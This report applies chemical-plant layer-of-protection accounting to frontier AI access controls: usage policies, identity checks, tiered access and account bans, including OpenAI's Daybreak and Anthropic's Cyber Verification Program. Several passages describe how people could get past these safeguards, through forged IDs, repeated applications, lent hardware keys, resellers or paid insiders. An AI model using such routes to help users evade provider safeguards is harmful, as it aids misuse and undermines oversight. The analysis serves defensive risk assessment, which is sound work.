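# Access Controls, Identity Checks and Usage Policies as Protection Layers for Frontier AI

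## What protection-layer accounting counts, and the four AI access measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Their developers try to keep them from people who would use them, for example, to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Some safeguards are technical and act on what the model writes. Others govern who may use the model and on what terms: a usage policy that every customer accepts, identity checks on customers, stronger models reserved for approved customers, and account bans after misuse. It is hard to say how much protection each of these access measures gives.

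The chemical industry uses a strict method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), to put that kind of figure on its own safeguards. LOPA gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of how often one cause will lead to one harm, given the safeguards between them. An analyst may count a safeguard only if it passes a short list of tests. Administrative controls, which work through rules, procedures, training or permissions rather than equipment, usually fail those tests. The AI access measures are mostly administrative in this sense.

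### One cause, one consequence

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook on the method, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001. Until then, plant teams had argued over how many safeguards were enough, and according to CCPS, the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won. In 2015, CCPS's *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* expanded the list of events and safeguards that an analyst may include. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses.

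Each analysis covers a single scenario, which starts with an initiating event: a pump stops, a gauge sticks, an operator opens the wrong valve. The event has a frequency, so many times per year. Between the event and the harm stand the independent protection layers, each of which could stop the scenario by itself. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. The harm happens only if the event occurs and every layer fails, so the analyst multiplies:

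harm frequency = initiating-event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The equation contains one frequency, and every term after it is a probability between zero and one. Some companies add probabilities for circumstances, such as a gas cloud igniting or someone standing nearby. Bridges and colleagues advise against most of these because they have often seen analysts add them just to bring a result under the limit.

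CCPS's *CHEF Manual* (2020), a teaching text for plant staff, includes a worked example about a tank of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid. If the level control fails, the tank overfills and releases 1,500 kilograms of the chemical into the air. The vapour can drift into a nearby building and kill up to three people.

| What happens | Factor | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The level control fails | 0.1 per year | once in 10 years |
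| The interlock that should stop the feed pump fails | 0.01 | once in 1,000 years |
| The gas detector that should close an emergency valve fails | 0.1 | once in 10,000 years |
| The alarm that should shut off the building's ventilation fails | 0.1 | once in 100,000 years |

The company in the example tolerates one such accident every 100,000 years. The estimate with the interlock meets that limit, so the analyst can stop there. Without the interlock, the estimate would be one accident every 1,000 years, a hundred times the tolerated rate. Analysts call this hundredfold reduction the interlock's credit.

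These figures are rough. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a typical factor could be ten times too high or too low, and they cite the nuclear industry as a warning. Operators seeking a licence had to show that a core meltdown would occur no more than once in a million years per reactor, and their calculations did so. But Bridges and colleagues count eight meltdowns, five of them publicly known, in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per thousand reactor-years. They conclude that any calculated frequency below once in 10,000 years is meaningless, which would include the final row of CCPS's tank example. In their view, the gap arises because the same people and management systems look after all the equipment in a plant. When maintenance slips, every factor in the equation gets worse together, but multiplying the factors assumes that this does not happen.

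### What a safeguard must show

*Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides from the safety-engineering firm Kenexis, requires a protection layer to be specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

A layer is specific if engineers designed it to stop the hazard in question. A spring-loaded relief valve, the standard example of a good layer, opens under excess pressure without anyone's help. But CCPS points out that a valve sized for a fire beside the tank may be too small for liquid flowing back from another vessel. In that case, the analyst can count it only in the fire scenario.

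The multiplication is valid only if each layer is independent, meaning that it works regardless of what started the trouble and which other layers have already failed. If an operator's mistake is the initiating event, Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* rules out that operator's own response as a layer. Bridges and colleagues go further and allow an analyst to use any one work group, such as a shift, only once per scenario.

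The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England shows what can go wrong when protection layers are not independent. According to *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* (Brazier, 2025), a single faulty level switch prevented both the alarm and the automatic pipeline shutdown from working. When one fault disables more than one safeguard, engineers call it a common-cause failure. After Buncefield, the British safety regulator had its laboratory review fifteen tank-overfill analyses from fuel-storage companies. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) reports that many of these analyses failed to show that the layers were independent, often because the same level gauge or controller appeared to be part of more than one layer.

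To count as dependable, a layer must cut the risk at least tenfold, which means a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or lower. The Kenexis slides give a PFD of 0.01 for a relief valve in clean service and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. A layer's PFD has to cover everything the layer needs in order to work. For a relief valve, that includes the hand-operated block valves on either side of it, which maintenance crews close and are supposed to reopen. Bridges and colleagues report that when several companies checked, the relief valves themselves failed on between 0.1 and 2 per cent of demands. The chance that someone had left a block valve shut was 1 to 4 per cent, even with a seal and a tag on it to prevent that. The committee behind CCPS's 2015 book therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with block valves at 0.1, ten times the Kenexis figure, until the site either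 proves a much lower error rate by independent audit or installs something better than a tag.

Auditable means that tests and records can confirm the claimed figure. It matters what the test checks. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012), written by staff at OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, describes a site that unloaded chlorine from railcars. Operators tested the emergency shutoff every day by pressing its button, but nobody checked whether the valves moved. Corrosion had built up inside them, and when a hose failed, the valves stayed open and a large cloud of chlorine left the site.

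CCPS has since lengthened the list to seven core attributes, including "access security", which means protecting the layer itself from tampering or unauthorised changes. Controlling access to an AI model is closer to controlling who may buy the plant's products, which this attribute does not cover.

### Fewer events or another layer

A protection layer acts after the initiating event. The Kenexis slides state this as a rule and explicitly exclude training and preventive maintenance. Such measures instead enter the equation through the frequency of the initiating event. Good procedures, checklists, refresher training and drills make human error rarer, as Bridges and colleagues note, and so lower that frequency.

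Reducing an initiating event's frequency to a tenth has the same arithmetic effect as adding a layer with a PFD of 0.1, but a safeguard should not be counted in both places. For example, CCPS suggests a failure probability of 0.01 per opportunity for an operator carrying out a routine step, which already assumes that the operator is well trained and neither stressed nor tired. If the step comes up once a month, the initiating event has a frequency of 0.12 per year. An analyst who then adds "operator training" as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 counts the training twice and lowers the estimate to 0.012 per year without any change in the plant.

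A measure that prevents one cause of an accident does not protect against the others. CCPS's manual relaxes the general rule slightly and recognises "pre-initiating" layers, such as a lock or seal on a bypass valve so that nobody leaves it open by mistake. The lock does not prevent an overfill if the level control fails. A high-level interlock with its own shutoff valve, correctly placed on the line, would stop the overfill whether the bypass was left open or the level control failed.

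Protection layers and training also require different evidence. An engineer can test a layer by staging the event, for instance by raising the level in a tank, and watching what the interlock does. Engineers can't stage the errors that training prevented, so to measure its effect they have to count errors over a long period with and without it. Few plants have enough errors for that comparison.

### Why rules, training and signs seldom count

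Lay and colleagues object to counting procedures as layers because procedures are part of normal operation. In their terms, a control keeps a process inside its normal range, and a safeguard acts once the process has left it. Operating procedures and training tell people how to run the plant under normal conditions, so if the process has left its normal range, those controls have by definition already failed. A team that lists them as safeguards is relying on them a second time. The OSHA authors say that teams should never do this, and they rank administrative measures as generally the least effective kind of safeguard.

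In one of the Buncefield-type analyses, the company multiplied its accident frequency by 0.2 for "staff training and familiarisation" and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together, the two factors reduced the estimated frequency tenfold. Chambers and colleagues found neither credit appropriate and suggested removing both.

Shared causes are another reason. Training should make a step automatic, but it depends on the same operator who skips the step when the shift is short-handed, and a short-handed shift weakens both the work and the checking of it. Also, hardly anyone has measured how often people do what a procedure requires. According to Bridges and colleagues, most companies have a programme for inspecting and testing equipment, but most have none for testing how their staff respond to critical alarms. Without such tests, companies have no probability of failure on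 demand (PFD) to enter for that response.

A warning sign has all these defects. It is there whether or not anything is going wrong, it depends on the attention of the person about to make the mistake, and no instrument records how many people read it and carried on. A sign may well prevent accidents, but an analyst has no defensible way to say how many.

By default, protection-layer accounting does not credit procedures, but there are exceptions. The 2008 conference paper *Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* notes that CCPS's first book gives procedures "little credit", and that there is often nothing else to rely on in batch work, start-ups and shutdowns. Analysts can assign a practised alarm response a 0.1 probability of failure on demand if the plant meets certain conditions.

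### The four AI access measures

Applying the same accounting to AI misuse requires an initiating event. A reasonable one is a person with a harmful purpose setting out to get a particular model's help. The frequency is then the number of such attempts per year, and a layer is something that stops the person once the attempt has begun. If the initiating event were later, such as a harmful request reaching the model, anything that kept the person from getting an account would lower the frequency instead of counting as a layer.

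A **usage policy** sets out the provider's rules on what customers may not do with a model. It covers terms of service and licence conditions, including those for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Customers accept it when they open an account or download the model, usually with a click. After that, it relies on customers choosing to comply. It gives the provider contractual grounds to close an account later, but the text itself blocks nothing, so it can affect someone with a harmful purpose only by deterring them from making an attempt. Filters and trained refusals that enforce similar rules inside the product are separate technical safeguards and would need their own probability of failure on demand (PFD).

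In a **know-your-customer (KYC) check**, a term from banking, a provider checks who a customer is and whether it may serve them. One part is identity verification, which ties an account to a real person, usually through a photograph of an identity document and a live selfie. The provider can also search sanctions lists or check whether a company exists and does what it claims to do. The check takes place when someone opens an account or asks for a more powerful service, and the provider may repeat it later. Providers can run it themselves or hire a specialist firm. The check covers only the people who go through it, so a reseller, which holds accounts with the provider and sells access to others, can bring in users whom the provider has never checked.

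**Tiered access.** Under tiered access, a provider gives its stronger or less restricted models only to customers who meet stricter conditions. A trusted-access programme, for example, admits vetted researchers or organisations to a restricted tier. First, a person or an automated procedure decides whom to admit. Software then checks each request against the permissions of the account that sent it and rejects those without the right permission. The software is much like plant equipment in that it runs on every request and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. But the rule about the block valves also applies, so the tier's PFD has to include the chance that the provider admitted the wrong person or that someone else has an approved customer's password. Those chances may be far larger than the chance of a software fault.

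**Account ban.** A ban, the last of the four measures, closes an account after the provider has detected misuse. It depends on detection just as an operator's response depends on an alarm. Automated monitoring or an outside tip raises a suspicion, and then staff or software decide whether to act on it. A ban stops further use through that account but cannot take back what the model has already written, so it protects only if it comes in time. Process engineers call the time available the maximum allowable response time, which runs from the first warning to the moment when no response can prevent the harm. The Kenexis slides give about twenty minutes as the minimum for an operator's response to count. Lay and colleagues describe a refinery that relied on an isolation valve which an operator could reach only by climbing three 15-foot ladders and walking across a hot pipe. However good the valve's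 condition, an operator could not have reached it quickly enough in an emergency. A ban likewise comes too late if the user has already collected a full set of instructions.

### Relief valve or warning sign

Unlike an equipment fault in a plant, a person refused by any of the four AI access measures can try again with another document, another name or somebody else's account. Suppose an identity check wrongly passes one bad applicant in ten, which in a plant would give it a PFD of 0.1. If the same person can apply ten times, and each try is independent, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An opportunist may give up after one refusal, but an organised criminal group probably will not, and a state-linked group can afford real documents and people willing to lend them. A PFD for an access measure therefore means little unless the analyst states which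 attacker class it applies to, where an attacker class is a group of would-be misusers with similar money, skill and persistence.

The four measures are also not clearly independent of each other. A restricted tier relies on the identity check to establish who the applicant is, and a ban relies on it to recognise a banned person who signs up again. A good forged document could therefore defeat all three, much as one level switch at Buncefield disabled both the alarm and the shutdown. An analyst who gave each of the three a 0.1 probability of failure and multiplied would claim a thousandfold reduction in risk, when the true figure might be closer to tenfold.

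A relief valve opens when pressure rises, whether or not anyone nearby has read the safety rules, and bench tests show how often it sticks. A warning sign works only if people read it and choose to obey. Of the four AI measures, the usage policy is most like the sign. The permission check in tiered access is most like the valve, provided that the right people hold the permissions. Identity checks and bans could resemble either, depending on how many false applicants get through, how much misuse the provider detects, and how long it takes to close the account.

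## Evidence from industrial plants: how a procedure earns credit

Plants give some procedures credit. The usual case is an operator's response to an alarm, in which a trained person works out what is wrong and closes a valve or stops a pump before the accident happens. Engineers call this a human-response layer. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, describe what a plant must do before an analyst may count one. They think many companies dismiss these layers too readily, since a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But the credit is small, and the plant must keep up drills, records and audits to retain it.

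### From a written rule to a practised response

The plant writes a troubleshooting guide for each alarm, covering what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. A fixed list of steps would rarely work because nobody knows what state the process will be in when the alarm sounds. Many companies put the guide on the control-room screen, one click away. The plant then trains every operator who might be on duty, including those who cover for illness and holidays. It tests them, keeps the results and audits the arrangement, typically after a year and then every five years.

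A response that meets these conditions normally gets a PFD of 0.1, the highest that still earns credit. Bridges and colleagues estimate that even where a plant manages fatigue, workload and training very well, the chance of a person getting a critical alarm wrong is about one in ten or slightly less. Some organisations claim the 0.1 simply because they have a written procedure and a training programme. Bridges and colleagues reject that claim, as they would for untested equipment.

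An analyst may credit each work group only once per scenario, so a second signature from the same shift normally earns nothing. In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) define a work group broadly. It includes supervisors, because they and their crews soon come to trust each other, and for the same reason maintenance and operations staff usually count as one group. A separate team can serve as a check only if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and has near-miss reports and audits showing that it does so. Bridges and Clark normally allow an exception to the once-per-scenario rule if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if the missed alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act.

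### Fitting the response into the time available

The maximum allowable response time starts when a measurement crosses its alarm limit, so any delay in the alarm itself uses some of it up. Engineers calculate it from how the process behaves, whatever they hope the operators can manage. The response has to pass a simple test:

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

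Detection can take seconds if an alarm sounds in a staffed control room. If operators find the problem on their rounds, the analyst has to assume that it began just after the previous round. INERIS's *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), a guide from the French institute for industrial risk, gives the example of a watchman who passes every two hours. The analyst then allows two hours for detecting a fire, plus the walk to the control station and the time the firefighting equipment takes to start.

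Bridges and colleagues use fixed values for decision time because analysts' estimates varied so much. They allow 5 minutes for a clear alarm in a simple unit and 10 minutes when the operator has to work out the cause. The 10-minute value comes from a 1983 handbook on nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90 per cent after 10 minutes and 99 per cent after 40. Bridges and Clark point out that nuclear control rooms always have several operators who could respond, while many chemical plants do not.

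Action time is the time needed to carry out the steps once the operator has chosen them. Two senior operators and an engineer can estimate it, or the plant can time it in a drill. Suppose an alarm leaves the operator 20 minutes to respond, and the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, ten to diagnose the problem and seven to reach and close a valve. The total is 18 minutes, which is within the limit. If the valve is stiff and takes ten minutes to close, the response takes more than 20 minutes and fails, however well the operator knows the procedure.

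Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a fault that nobody has seen before. They class it as "beyond LOPA", so the response gets no credit. An operator has no guide to follow for such a fault and cannot have practised for it. The same limit would apply to an AI provider's account bans when the misuse is of a new kind.

### Four ways to support the figure

Bridges and colleagues rank four ways a plant can back up its PFD, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, generic data from other sites, a calculated prediction, and the plant's own data.

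Expert judgement is enough if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can respond alone, and can tell whether the action worked. The plant may then use a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation. This is lenient for authors who insist that a procedure and training are not enough, because a response can earn credit without anyone having measured its failure rate.

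The calculated prediction is more demanding. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, which Bridges and colleagues treat as the lowest possible, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as practice, stress and fatigue. The practice factor for someone who meets or rehearses an alarm once a year is about 27, which gives an error rate of 0.022. High stress doubles that rate, and the slight fatigue that they consider normal in the industry doubles it again to 0.088, just inside the limit. If the response also depends on two people talking to each other, the usual communication factor of 3 raises the error rate to 0.26, and the layer gets no credit.

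Small changes in judgement can therefore change the result substantially. Bridges and Clark apply an earlier version of the formula to an overheating chemical tank. They calculate a PFD of 0.047 when a control-room operator has to direct a colleague in the field, and 0.005 when the operator can do everything alone and watch the result on video. INERIS cites a 1985 European exercise in which fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated the chance of human failure in the same nuclear incident. The methods proved hard to apply, and the results depended heavily on the experts' own assessments.

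### What 98 clean drills prove

The plant gets its own data by watching people respond to alarms. Three chemical companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, tested 12 alarm responses this way. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. An operator who took the wrong action or took too long failed. The companies tested each response between 5 and 12 times, for a total of 98 tests, and nobody failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, and the time limits were 10 to 30 minutes.

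Bridges and colleagues record an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of zero for each response and credit each with the standard 0.1. But a short run of successes is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the drills have not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence.

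| Tests without a failure | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 98 | 3% |

None of the 12 responses had, on its own, the 29 clean tests needed to show a PFD of 0.1. One of them, for high temperature in a generator at the American plant, had six clean tests, so its true failure rate could be nearly four in ten.

The drills were also easier than a real emergency. A card took the place of the alarm, so the drills did not test whether operators would notice an alarm. Operators also knew that nothing would explode. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the failure rate seen in drills to allow for stress, but this has no effect when the drills show no failures. If the doubling is applied to the upper limit on the failure rate instead, the drills have to show a rate below 5 per cent, which takes 59 tests without a failure. Staff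 at the plants also saw the problem, and suggested adding surprise and disorientation to the drills or using simulators to test whether operators detect the alarm.

Time is another difficulty. According to Bridges and Clark, organisations normally allow a PFD of 0.1 only when the operator has at least 20 minutes to respond, although some accept 10 or even 5 if everything happens in the control room. Only two of the 12 responses had 20 minutes or more.

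### The case for pooling

The 98 tests look much better when pooled. They put the failure rate below 3 per cent, or 6 per cent after doubling for stress, which is well within 0.1. Bridges and colleagues argue that a plant may pool results when similarly qualified people perform similar tasks, because people process information and act in much the same way across such tasks. The three sites agreed because they had seen the same results whether one operator handled different alarms or different operators handled the same alarm.

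That observation is weak evidence. A response that failed one time in five would still get through five tests without a failure about a third of the time. There were too few drills to tell a good response from a poor one, so they could not show that all 12 were alike. Pooling across companies is even harder to defend, because a plant's own data is collected to capture local conditions. On their own, the American plant's 18 tests and the Canadian plant's 20 are too few. The Malaysian plant had 60, and it would just pass after the adjustment for stress if its six responses belong in one group.

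Pooling is attractive because full testing takes a lot of staff time. Bridges and Clark give the example of a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms, which makes 2,600 pairs of operator and alarm. Testing every pair each year would take about 430 hours, or 22 hours per operator. If all the pairs are alike, a random sample of 131 is enough, at about an hour per operator. If the sample has eight failures, or four after the adjustment for stress, all 130 responses would lose their credit. If the alarms fall into ten groups, the plant needs 91 tests for each group, or 910 in total. Operators and other specialists have to decide together which tasks are similar enough to share a group, and that decision can change the amount of testing sevenfold.

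Nuclear plants spend more time on operator training and testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to test their operators every year on procedures for abnormal conditions. One plant sets aside 60 hours a year per operator, about 3 per cent of working time, for practising responses to critical alarms.

### The locked valve beside the relief valve

Administrative controls also matter for layers that appear to be pure hardware, such as the relief valve with its tagged block valve. Bridges and colleagues estimate the probability that somebody has left the block valve shut at 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 0.001 to 0.02 that the relief valve itself fails.

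The protection fails if either valve fails, so the two probabilities roughly add up, to about 0.011 at best and 0.06 at worst. In the worst case, fitting the best available relief valve would only reduce the total to 0.041, because the tag would be as unreliable as before. The default PFD of 0.1 for the pair is a cautious rounding of these figures.

The plant can claim more credit if it proves by independent audit that its staff leave block valves shut less than 0.5 per cent of the time. An auditor relying only on clean inspections would have to find 598 valves open in a row, by the same arithmetic as for the drills. It may be easier to replace the tag with hardware. A three-way valve can switch between two relief valves without ever closing both paths. Position switches can prevent the unit from starting while a block valve is shut. A captive key, which can be removed only when the block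 valve is in the right position, has a PFD of 0.01 and costs between $500 and $1,000.

Even the key depends on rules. Bridges and colleagues say that only one person on the site should have access to the key-making machine, and that the site must not tolerate copies. The hardware makes the administrative part small enough to guard, but the credit still depends on that part. INERIS similarly gives any barrier that combines people and equipment the rating of its weakest part.

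### A rating that can fall to zero

INERIS initially gives human barriers more credit than Bridges and colleagues do. A barrier that is independent, suited to its task and fast enough starts at confidence level 2, which means a hundredfold reduction in risk. Assessors then subtract one or two levels for each weakness they find in detection, diagnosis or action. Level 1 means a tenfold reduction, and level 0 means no reduction.

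INERIS's starting point is hard to reconcile with the figure of 0.1 that it quotes from an industry standard for an operator's response to an alarm. The French environment ministry is stricter and tells its inspectors to allow an operator no more than level 1 without special justification, or level 2 if a third party checks the work. But INERIS's deductions quickly lower the level. The barrier loses one level if the alarm competes with a few others, and may lose its last if the operator must carry out the steps in a strict order. The four screening questions that Bridges and colleagues use cover neither problem, so the same response could receive a PFD of 0.1 under their method.

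The French method also requires a site visit and a working group that includes the operators. The group compares the written procedure with how people actually do the task. INERIS considers this essential because workers constantly adapt rules to circumstances, sometimes for the better.

INERIS also rates checks that people make before a dangerous activity begins. These resemble identity checks more than alarm responses do. In its example, an operator measures the acidity of a mixture before starting a reaction, and the company's laboratory measures it again. The second check can add at most one confidence level, rather than its full rating, because colleagues who trust each other may make informal arrangements.

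*Use of Procedural Based Controls in Layer of Protection Analysis* offers a checklist for judging whether a procedure can count as an independent layer. *Procedural Safeguard Reliability* (2015) describes a procedural safeguard as a combination of a document, a worker and equipment, and notes that it is often unclear how far a plant can rely on all three. A checklist can confirm that each is in place, but a failure rate still has to come from one of the four kinds of evidence.

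INERIS's method can assess the particular actions that people take under a procedure or a permit system, but not the procedure or system itself. INERIS also excludes prohibitions such as "no smoking" and "no entry", which it calls symbolic barriers. Whether people obey them depends mainly on emotional, social and cultural influences, which INERIS leaves to specialists in psychology and sociology. An AI provider's usage policy is a prohibition of this kind.

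## Published requirements: what identity checks and trusted-access programmes demand

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and publish the conditions for joining. These require much more than clicking to accept a usage policy. Software enforces some conditions. For example, an individual account without the right kind of security key does not get the less restricted model. Others rely on the applicant's promise, such as a company's promise to break into only those systems it has permission to test. Both kinds appear in the same application, so readers have to separate them to see how much of either programme an engineer could test.

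### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A provider often cannot tell from a cybersecurity request whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable cybersecurity model, to refuse plainly malicious requests. It also ran classifiers, which are programs that scan requests for signs of misuse. Both measures could get in the way of honest security work. Trusted Access for Cyber, which began on 5 February 2026, let security workers identify themselves so that they would face fewer refusals. Teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

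On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added further tiers. Customers in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI promised in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) to decide admission using "clear, objective criteria", such as KYC and identity verification, and to automate the process over time.

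The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, relaxes the safeguards on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for authorised offensive work, such as breaking into a company's systems to test its defences. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed test requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them for an ordinary customer and 2.0 per cent for a Blue member. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0 per cent.

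On these figures, an impostor would gain almost nothing from Blue access and nearly everything from Red access. But the test measured only whether the model complied. In a separate test, models had to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, into a full exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 steps. Wrongly admitting someone to Blue can therefore matter too, at least for tasks the model is willing to do.

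OpenAI has since tightened both tiers. In August it described Blue and Red as open to approved individuals and organisations, but it now accepts only organisations for Red, with an exception for a few individuals who already have access. Blue members get the standard safeguards on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval on top of Red. Each new model can therefore change how the tiers differ, and an assessment of the August version would already be out of date.

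### The hardware key and what it leaves open

An individual applying for Blue must first have a paid plan and turn on a set of login protections, which OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes as a defence against account takeover. These protections disable passwords and codes sent by email or text message, and the applicant instead registers at least two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The applicant can start the identity check only after completing these steps. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government identity document, KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Persona, an outside company, verifies the applicant's identity. OpenAI then reviews the application and may reject it even if the applicant has passed the identity check.

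The hardware key holds a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces the password. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager do not count, because OpenAI wants a credential that nobody can copy off the device. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks. Two models from one manufacturer are currently ineligible. An engineer can test this requirement like an interlock, by trying to register a phone passkey instead of a hardware key and seeing whether the account gets access.

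In August, OpenAI announced that the requirement would apply to all individual accounts from 1 September 2026, but its current terms give existing members until 1 October. Members without a key can still use ChatGPT, but they return to standard access. Members who later turn off the login protections or remove their last qualifying key can lose approval, and must then repeat the identity check and go through another review.

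The key makes it much harder for an outsider to use an approved member's account, because a stolen password is no longer any use. Apart from software faults, a restricted tier's other weakness is that OpenAI may have approved the wrong person, and the key does nothing about that. It also can't stop a member from lending or selling it. A member who loses the key can regain the account with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. A thief who has the recovery key could try the same, though the wait gives the owner some time to notice.

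When an organisation applies, Persona emails the contact person named in the application and runs a "Know Your Business" check, the equivalent of KYC for companies. OpenAI then does its own checks of eligibility and suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires Red customers to enforce single sign-on, so that every employee logs in through the company's own system. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API, the interface that a customer's own software uses, must by default come from approved internet addresses. Access stays off until one of the customer's administrators turns it on for particular people or projects.

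That administrator decides which employees get access. OpenAI may check a business customer through its organisation rather than checking each user's identity, so an employee can reach the restricted models without showing Persona a passport. An analyst assessing this route needs to know how likely the customer is to let in the wrong person, and OpenAI cannot measure that from its own applications.

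Both routes also depend on members' promises to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and to keep the access for internal use. Members may not resell it or pass on requests from their own customers. A company can set aside a separate project for Daybreak and limit who uses it, but OpenAI warns that enabling a project does not make third-party use acceptable. The software checks that a request comes from the approved project, but it cannot directly detect whether an outsider paid an employee to send it.

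### When Anthropic asks for identification

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during what it calls routine platform integrity checks, or because of other safety and compliance measures. It does not list the capabilities or say what behaviour prompts an integrity check. The policy is narrower than the one described in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*, which reported that users would soon need a passport or driving licence to use Claude.

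This vagueness may be deliberate, since publishing the trigger would help people avoid it. But it also means outsiders cannot estimate what share of misusers face the check. If the check stops nine in ten of the misusers it examines but examines only one in five, it stops 18 per cent of all misusers. The PFD over all attempts is then 0.82, far too high for the check to earn credit as a protection layer.

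Persona also carries out Anthropic's checks. It asks for an original, physical government photo ID, which the user must have in hand, and may ask for a live selfie taken by phone. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. Users verifying for an organisation also give its legal name, address and business registration number. Users get several attempts and, if they still fail, can ask Anthropic to review the case.

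Since both companies use Persona, their checks may fail for the same reason. A forged passport that fools Persona for one company might well fool it for the other, although each company makes its own decision afterwards and could configure the checks differently.

### Getting access to Mythos

Mythos is Anthropic's most capable class of models for cybersecurity and biology. At first, Anthropic chose most of the organisations that could use it, although open-source maintainers could apply. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting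 access.

On 6 October, Anthropic greatly widened access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program. The programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the following terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Finding and checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
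| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a track record in security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

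At first, Anthropic usually chose who could use a Mythos model. Six months later, the lowest tier required a paid subscription, an identity check, a few security settings and a description of the applicant's work. Defense Access does not unlock exploit development, and Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data. Still, two days is a short time to check whether an applicant's description of their work is true. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review each new applicant in depth.

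For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate listed on the issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. An established testing firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE system's public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed.

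These conditions would stop most opportunists, because they are unlikely to have founded a testing firm a year in advance. They are weaker against a well-funded group with real expertise. A CVE credit proves that someone can find flaws, which capable attackers can also do, and such a group would need little more than time to meet the one-year registration requirement. The evidence establishes competence better than intent. A PFD for this tier would have to differ greatly between attacker classes.

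An unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven days, so the ten tries in the earlier identity-check example would take at least nine weeks. A reviewer can also recognise the same name and documents, which makes repeated applications less independent than assumed in that example. The waiting period would give even less protection against someone who applies under a new identity each time.

### Software settings and signed statements

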